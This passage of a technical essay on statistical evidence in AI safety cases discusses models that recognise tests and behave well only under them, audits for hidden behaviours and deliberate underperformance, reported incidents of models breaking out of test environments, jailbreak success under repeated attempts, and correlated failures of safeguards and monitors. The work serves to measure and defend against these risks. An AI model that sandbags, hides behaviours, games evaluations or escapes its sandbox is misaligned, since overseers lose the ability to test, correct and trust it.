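likelihood ratio = [a + (1 − a)(1 − p1)^n] / (1 − p0)^n

With a = 50% and p1 = 1%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.503 if an acceptable system never fails, and 5,200 give 0.500. If an acceptable system fails 0.5% of the time, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 6.8. They make danger more likely because an acceptable system would probably have failed at least once, whereas a dangerous one that recognised the tests would not. With these rates, no number of clean trials can lower the odds of danger.

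The limit comes from assuming that the model recognises either every test or none. If it instead had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, its failure rate on the tests would halve, and doubling the number of tests would make up for it. The all-or-nothing assumption is more realistic when the tests share a scaffold or a style, because they probably share the same clues. Kaur uses information theory to make a similar point, that if a single policy governs the model's behaviour in every test, the tests together cannot provide more evidence than that policy allows.

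Nobody can measure *a* directly, because it describes how the system would behave if it were dangerous. The measurements of evaluation awareness described earlier give some guidance, but a safety case still has to state a value for *a* and defend it. If the case needs a likelihood ratio below that value, the remaining evidence has to come from another source, such as monitoring real use, rather than from more tests of the same kind.

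### Positive controls

A developer can measure q1 by running the evaluation on a positive control, a system known to have the problem. Kaur says red-team reports almost never include this measurement. The developer can estimate q0 by running the same evaluation on systems believed to be acceptable. The evaluators should not know which system is which, because people who expect to find a problem will probably look harder.

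Supporting a high detection rate takes many controls. If an evaluation catches five out of five controls, the 95% lower limit on q1 is only 55%, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result could be as high as 0.45 even with no false alarms. Showing that q1 is at least 90% takes 29 controls with no misses, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. These figures assume that the controls are independent, but 29 models that one team trained with one method may be closer to a single trial.

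The harder assumption is that deliberately built dangerous models resemble ones that arise by accident. A problem that a developer trains into a model over a few hours may leave different traces from one that develops over a long training run. A model that can recognise tests may also behave better than the control did. In that case, Kaur notes, the measured q1 is too high for the real target. Recent experiments suggest that how researchers build a control can matter as much as how they look for the problem.

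### What the auditing experiments found

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to users or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used two further methods to train the models not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a hit if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

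With ordinary chat alone, the investigator had a hit rate of 35.5%. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to an average of 58.0% across four equal-sized groups of models. The hit rates were 87% and 83% on the two groups trained on documents, so the average for the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A developer who used only document-trained controls would have greatly overestimated how well the tool works.

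Detection rates also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference in only 17. When given summaries of ready-made test conversations, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A safety case should therefore quote the detection rate for the specific problem it claims to rule out.

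The hit rates are only a rough guide to q1. An auditor of an unfamiliar system has to decide whether any of the ten guesses is true, which the experiment did not test. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate q0.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. It describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that did not. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might mislead an investigator. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

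That team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. Taken at face value, these results put q1 at 50% and q0 at 100%, so an alarm from this team would have been evidence that a model was harmless. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The exact 95% interval for q1 runs from 1% to 99%, and the one for q0 runs from 29% to 100%. Taylor and colleagues warn that their data cannot support quantitative detection rates. The false alarms still matter, and a report that gave only the number of underperformers caught would have left them out.

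In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the underperformer it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. That may not matter for a safety case about capabilities, because a developer can train the model before measuring what it can do and rely less on detecting underperformance. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now.

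They also explain why their results could be wrong in either direction for real systems. One team deliberately trained the models to underperform, which may have made the underperformance harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. But that training may also have made it easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. In an easier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked.

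Because the results vary so much, a developer should report the detection rate separately for each way of building the controls and use the lowest rate in the likelihood ratio. The safety case then only has to assume that a naturally dangerous model would be no harder to catch than the hardest control. That assumption is still unproven, but it is weaker than assuming that natural models resemble the average control.

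Real incidents can serve as unplanned controls. After its Claude systems broke into other organisations' computers during security tests, Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and another set of classifiers would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. Catching three incidents out of three gives a 95% lower limit of only 37% on the detection rate. The developers of any safeguard built after the incidents also already knew what to look for.

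### A search that missed part of the record

Anthropic's search for those incidents shows another way to overestimate detection. The chance that a search finds an incident is the share of relevant records it covers multiplied by the chance that it recognises an incident in those records. Developers tend to measure the chance of recognition and assume that the search covers every relevant record.

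Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had begun the scan after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. To disclose its own incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search. The company discovered the missing set only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

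Checking how well the search recognised incidents in the transcripts it covered could not have revealed this gap. The first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%, and the calculation leaves out any incidents still unknown. The number of transcripts searched is also a poor guide to coverage, so a developer needs an independent list to compare the transcripts with, such as network logs showing which test machines contacted outside addresses.

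The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found all four known incidents again. If the four are independent, the 95% lower limit on the search's detection rate is 47%. At that rate, it would miss a fifth incident more than half the time. The true rate may well be much higher, but Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the search, so finding them again is weak evidence for a higher rate.

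The first stage of this search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only about 2% of the transcripts. Checking a random sample of the other 98% would not rule out a few serious incidents. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the 95% upper limit on the share containing incidents would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. Anthropic could learn more by adding staged incidents of several kinds to the full collection, without telling the people who run the search, and measuring what share reach the final review. This detection rate also matters for Anthropic's broader argument from the absence of observed misalignment, because finding none is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed it.

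## Test the extrapolation to rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure and wants to claim that the system fails less than once in a million uses. By the rule of three, these tests support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The developer has to extrapolate to make the claim from 3,000 tests. They score each test by how close the system came to failing, then assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, where the scores are highest. This assumption is part of the likelihood model, and it often affects the answer more than the data do.

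*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scales up a failure rate that its tests measured, which requires no assumption about the tail.

### Two tails that fit the same data

Suppose that 10% of tests score above 1 and 1% score above 2, and that a score above 8 means serious harm. An exponential tail and a power law both fit these two points exactly:

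exponential: P(score > x) = 10^(−x)

power law: P(score > x) = 0.1 × x^(−3.32)

| Score above | Exponential tail | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 385 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

For a service with a million requests a day, the exponential tail predicts one serious harm every 100 days and the power law predicts 100 a day. A tail that stops at a score of 4 can fit the same two points and predicts no serious harms.

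More tests would help to choose between the exponential tail and the power law. In 1,000 tests, the exponential tail predicts one score above 3 and the power law predicts 2.6, a difference too small to distinguish them reliably. In 10,000 tests, the exponential tail predicts one score above 4 and the power law predicts ten. The chance of seeing no score above 4 would then be 37% under the exponential tail but only about 0.005% under the power law.

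That would rule out this power law, but not every dangerous tail. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind that always scores above 8, and the rest follow the exponential tail. A run of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of including no request of that kind. The exponential tail would then fit the data well but underestimate the probability of a score above 8 by a factor of 1,000.

### The Challenger O-rings

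The best-known real example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about launching the next morning, when the forecast temperature was 31°F. The shuttle had flown 23 times before, never below 53°F. They were worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Challenger launched, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

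Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what the data available that night could have shown. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, to relate temperature to the chance of erosion in a joint's primary O-ring. They combined that curve with the later steps leading to a disaster and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F.

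In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) fitted six models to the same 138 observations (six joints on each of 23 flights). He weighted the models equally at first, then updated the weights on the data.

| Model | Mean estimate of the chance of erosion per joint at 31°F | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic curve, as in Dalal and colleagues | 90% | 29% |
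| Probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic curve, adding leak-test pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic curve, adding temperature squared | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

The first five models give almost the same predictions at the temperatures the shuttle had flown in and differ only in the colder range where nobody had data, so a good fit to past flights was no reason to prefer one of them. Combining all six widened the 90% interval for erosion at 31°F from 50–100% to 33–100%. In Draper's terms, using the logistic model alone implied as much information as observing three joints at 31°F, whereas combining the models implied about as much as observing one.

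The choice of model changed the estimate greatly but would not have changed the decision. Every model with reasonable support put the chance of erosion above 50%. The one reassuring model assumed that temperature has no effect. Some of the people involved in the launch decision favoured that view, but the data gave it little support. In the two-tail example, however, the choice of tail could determine whether releasing the system is justified.

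### What extreme-value theory settles

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, narrows the choice of tails. If the distribution of the highest of n independent scores, suitably rescaled, approaches a limit as n grows, that limit must belong to one of three families, according to the theorem as stated in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The Fréchet family covers heavy tails such as power laws, the Gumbel family covers lighter tails such as the exponential, and the Weibull family covers tails with an upper bound.

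A developer cannot use the theorem to determine which family applies or how large n must be before the limit is a good approximation. The exponential, power-law and bounded tails in the example belong to three different families, so the theorem allows all of them.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A jailbreak that failed once may still succeed one time in 10,000, so this probability carries information even when no test has failed. The forecast then has four steps:

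1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular output.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries in deployment.

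Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^−6 and the riskiest 0.1% above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

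Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Another method, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

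The choice of tail mattered more when they forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. Forecasts from the straight line were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and those from the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The normal distribution's error also grew with the number of test queries. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family too, so choosing the right family is not enough for a good forecast.

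These tests cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, with queries drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic, because the tails in the two-tail example differ by a factor of ten at a score of 4 and by a factor of 10,000 at a score of 8, which is not much further along the plot.

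### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified two assumptions behind the straight-line forecast. The tail must stay straight all the way out to deployment scale, and the test set must contain the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They divide the forecast's error into corresponding parts:

- Noise in the highest test scores affects every system in the same way, apart from scale. With ten scores and the usual way of plotting them, it tends to make the forecast too high.
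- Curvature makes the forecast too high if the true tail is lighter than exponential, and too low if it is heavier.
- A missing kind of input makes the forecast too low.

They then tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

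As a remedy, they propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In a game where the model has to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. But when they trained without a constraint that stops the model from becoming riskier, the forecast error fell while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A safety case that relies on such training therefore needs to report the measured risk as well as the forecast error.

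### Estimates of tail shape are unstable

A developer could try to estimate the tail's shape from the data instead of assuming it. The usual measure is the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a power law and negative for a tail with an upper bound. In the two-tail example, the indices are 0 and about 0.30.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the index for toxicity scores from four open-weight models and ran into three problems. The first was sample size. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. An error of 0.28 is almost as large as the gap in index between the two tails in the example, which give estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

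The second problem was the scorer, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1. Many toxic responses scored close to 1, which made the tails look heavy, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices in the extreme tail fell to between −0.18 and 0.

The third was the choice of where the tail begins. Two of the models appeared to have different tails at one of the five cut-offs tried but not at the other four, so reporting only that one cut-off would have given a publishable result.

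Zhou recommends fixing the sample size in advance. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices takes at least 1,570 tail scores per system, or about 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5% of scores. On real data, the protocol has so far only rejected claims, so we don't yet know whether it can confirm a true one.

### Making rare failures common

Other researchers alter the system or its inputs until the failure is common, measure how often it occurs, and use that to calculate the real failure rate. In the main technique, importance sampling, the tester samples from the altered version and weights each failure by its probability under the real version divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates the real failure rate.

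*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's internal output scores. On small language models, importance sampling did better, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It traces one source of bias in the extrapolation to how the method splits each internal activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples. This assumes the parts are independent, but they can depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated.

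*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful responses by steering the model's activations to create an unsafe version. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the developer's safety training instead. It compares the model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, reverses the change, and continues past the model as it was before fine-tuning until failures are common. It then measures the failure rate and how fast it changes at one point, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the fine-tuned model.

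In the main example, the failure is a piece of code that could leak a secret through its running time. At the chosen point, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. The fine-tuned model lies 5.5 steps further back, and the method assumes that each step divides the failure rate by the same factor. Any error in that factor compounds over the 5.5 steps, so if the true factor were 20% larger than the estimate, the forecast failure rate would be 2.7 times too high.

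When the method's estimates were checked against direct counts, 37 of 41 were within a factor of three, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On more realistic programming tasks, the largest errors were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

Importance sampling on the same responses was often more accurate, but it was badly wrong when the altered model failed in different ways from the real one. For one task, none of the real model's known failures appeared among the altered model's. The importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was 50 times too low, because the interval could not account for failures absent from the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report both estimates, and a large gap between them is a useful warning.

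Their evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, short pieces of code and fixed prompts, so it does not cover the variety of requests in deployment. The method also needs the word probabilities of both versions, which a developer has but an outside reviewer of a closed model usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses only prompts and responses to estimate how often models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. Its estimates depend strongly on which other model supplies the prompts, so a report has to name that model next to the probability.

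### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker can send one request many times, and here the important tail consists of the requests that are hardest to break. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it resists k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet researchers had found that, averaged over many requests, success often follows a power law:

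−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. A few requests have such a low p that they last through very many attempts, and as k grows they make up nearly all of the requests left. Under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

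The average success rate on the first attempt is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Suppose the average is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them will succeed within 1,000 attempts. If the chances instead vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, which has the same average, only about 37% will. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) bases its forecasts on a beta distribution and shows that the first parameter controls how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls.

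Assuming a power law can make a system look safer than it is. In the jailbreak data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, success against Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster with repeated attempts than any power law. All 159 prompts eventually worked, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the rise.

They recommend fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the curve from that. On simulated data with a known answer, this cut the relative error in the exponent b about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve directly. The method still requires an assumption about how success rates are spread among prompts that never worked in the sample. After 1,000 failed attempts, a prompt that works once in 100,000 attempts looks the same as one that never works, but an attacker with a million attempts would get the first one to work.

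### Checks to run before relying on a forecast

The most useful check is to forecast something the developer can already measure. A developer with 100,000 scored prompts can fit the tail to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 99,000 and compare the forecast with the actual highest score. Repeating this with many random subsets shows the typical error and how often the forecast is too low, which matters more for safety. The developer should choose the scale, the cut-off and the number of top scores before seeing these results.

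Random subsets contain roughly the same mixture of prompts, so they are a weak test of whether a kind of input is missing. A harder test is to leave out a whole category, such as one family of attacks, and use the remaining prompts to forecast the worst case for the full set. If the forecast is far too low, the developer has evidence that an unknown category could also make the worst case much worse than forecast.

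The next step is to fit different tails to the same scores, including at least one light tail and one heavy one, and a bounded tail if the score has a real upper limit. The developer can discard any that clearly fail on the held-out data. The safety case should report the range of forecasts from all the remaining tails, not just a confidence interval from the best-fitting one. If the tolerable rate for scores above 8 is one in a million, the exponential tail in the example gives a rate 100 times below that limit, while the power law gives a rate 100 times above it. If the safety case reported only the exponential tail, readers would not see that its conclusion depends on the choice of tail.

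Finally, the case should state how far out the forecast has been tested, next to how far out the argument uses it. With 100,000 prompts, the check above tests a hundredfold extrapolation. Forecasting the worst of a billion requests from the full set takes a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, so even a perfect record on the check leaves a further factor of 100 untested. If the risk that far out is tolerable under some surviving tails but not others, the developer can still make the weaker claim that the data support. In the example, that claim is that no more than one request in 1,000 scores above 4, which holds under both tails.

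## Check whether safeguards and lines of evidence fail together

Developers can seldom show by testing that a single safeguard has a very low miss rate, so they may combine several. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates can understate the combined rate if they share a cause of failure. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If they miss independently, all three miss only 0.1% of attempts. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three, that cause alone lets through 1% of attempts. If the remaining misses are independent, the total is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate if all misses were independent.

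Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The multiplication that always holds uses conditional miss rates:

P(all three miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

In the example, the three terms are 10%, 18% and 59%. Safeguard C misses 10% of all attempts but 59% of those that get past A and B, because more than half of those come from the shared cause. A safety case that multiplies 10% × 10% × 10% assumes that B and C work as well on the attempts that get past A as on attempts in general.

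### The beta-factor model

Nuclear risk assessors have had to deal with this since they began calculating the chance that all of a reactor's backup pumps or generators fail at once. Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model in 1975. It uses one extra number, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each of n components fails with probability q:

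chance that all n fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]^n

The table applies the formula to safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful attempts.

| β | All of three safeguards miss | All of four safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With three safeguards, a β of only 1% doubles the combined miss rate. At 10%, adding a fourth safeguard has almost no effect, whereas it would cut the combined miss rate tenfold if the safeguards were independent. Improving the existing safeguards may not help much either. If the developer halves the misses that each one makes for its own reasons, the combined miss rate falls only from 1.07% to 1.01%, so the effort is better spent on finding the shared cause.

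The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every component in the group. American nuclear assessors now mostly use extensions that also allow for causes affecting, say, two pumps out of three. They can estimate the parameters for these models from past failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) provides such estimates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using failure data collected through 2020. AI developers have no comparable public record, so a developer who uses a β has to justify it from its own tests or show that the safety case holds across a range of values.

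### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, the versions all run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

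Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted 28th program.

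Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

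Versions written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two shared failures, but there were 325.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and rule out ambiguity in the specification. The program written by the programmer with the most real-time experience also shared several faults with other programs.

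The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other software, and that N-version programming can still be worthwhile if its users allow for shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to attacks from supporters of the method. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But if one language model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than programs by 27 different people.

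### Why some inputs defeat every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, explain how programs that people wrote separately can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input x. Two versions drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs in use gives:

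P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, so independence is the best case, and it occurs only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

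With safeguards the effect can be much larger. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 2% of easy attempts and 82% of hard ones, and that a tenth of attempts are hard. Each then misses 10% of attempts overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%. But even if the safeguards fail independently among attempts of the same difficulty, all three miss about 0.1 × 0.82³, or 5.5%, of attempts, which is 55 times as many. The joint miss rate also depends on the operational profile, meaning the mix of attempts the safeguards face. If attackers learn which attempts are hard and make only those, it rises to 55% with the same safeguards.

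Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical set of program versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs were harder than others, to a degree they thought reasonable, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. On inputs where more than half of all versions fail, adding versions makes the majority vote worse. Safeguards avoid that problem if any one of them can block an attempt, but their joint miss rate can never fall below the share of attempts that get past every safeguard of that kind.

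Testing can increase the overlap between failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If a developer tunes two AI safeguards on the same collection of attacks, both will improve on those attacks, and the attacks they still miss will tend to come from the same group, those left out of the collection.

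Independent failure is the best case only when the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that two deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. A log of outgoing network connections and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might complement each other in this way, but only measurement can show whether they do.

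### Language models share mistakes

The AI counterpart of the 27 programs is a panel of language models that judge or monitor the same outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models using results from HELM, a public set of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points to this rate, and pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. These data suggest that choosing a monitor from another company reduces shared errors only a little, and that the overlap may grow as models improve.

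*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If they had each erred independently on half the questions, they would all have missed the same question only about once in 33,000. Some of the 1.6% may be questions whose official answer is wrong, which would look the same as a shared error.

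That ambiguity also affects *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test with 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. The paper lists similar training data, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible reasons. It found too few shared errors to establish how strong the effect is, but its warning that agreement between model families does not prove an answer correct is consistent with the larger studies.

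*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Under the design-effect formula used earlier for clustered prompts, a panel of nine judges carries as much information as two independent judges if the correlation between the nine judges' errors is about 0.44. A safety case that reports unanimous approval from nine judges should therefore also report this correlation.

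### When one model monitors another

These studies measured answers to set questions, which is a different task from monitoring an agent at work. They still give a reason to distrust a detection rate that a developer measured on planted bad actions. An agent takes some of its own bad actions because it wrongly believes they are harmless, and a monitor built from the same model may share that belief.

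Suppose a monitor misses 10% of planted bad actions. In 30% of the agent's real bad actions, the monitor shares the agent's misconception and misses every one. If it misses 10% of the rest, it misses 37% of the real bad actions overall. The agent and monitor may also fail together when the agent misbehaves deliberately, because training that gave the agent an unwanted aim may have given the monitor the same one. A developer who uses models from one family in both roles should measure how often the monitor detects failures that the agent produced itself, and compare that with the rate for a monitor from a different family.

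The same approach works for a whole set of safeguards. The developer runs every safeguard on the same harmful attempts, including those that an earlier one would have blocked, and records which safeguards missed each attempt. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of 1,000 separate attempts. If they failed independently, we would expect any given pair to share ten misses and all three to share one. If all three instead miss 11 of the same attempts, the joint miss rate is 1.1%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.55% to 1.96%, so the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three miss rates is clearly wrong.

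A good result is harder to confirm. If no attempt gets past all three, the 95% upper limit is still 0.3%, and supporting a joint rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. Five such safeguards would have a multiplied miss rate of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 attempts to support. Multiplying the rates was meant to avoid tests on this scale. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software at extremely high levels of reliability. They also did not think the subjective arguments for independence were strong enough to take it as given.

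### When a second argument adds confidence

Lines of evidence can also share causes of failure. The nuclear industry calls an argument "multi-legged" if it has several separate lines of evidence for one claim. The safety case for the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor in England had two legs. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) asked how much confidence a second leg adds.

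They separate two sources of doubt. Even if a leg's assumptions are true, its evidence leaves some chance, α, that the claim is false. There is also a chance, p, that the assumptions are false, in which case they cautiously treat the claim as false. For one leg:

doubt = α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 10%, doubt about the claim is 19% and confidence is 81%. More tests of the same kind reduce α but not p, so confidence from this leg cannot exceed 90%.

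A second leg of equal strength helps if its assumptions could be true when the first leg's are false. Let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, again cautiously, that two sound legs are no better than one, so the doubt becomes α(1 − r) + r.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
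| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

In the top row, the second leg adds nothing, however much work went into it. In the bottom row, it removes all the doubt from the assumptions, leaving only the doubt in the evidence.

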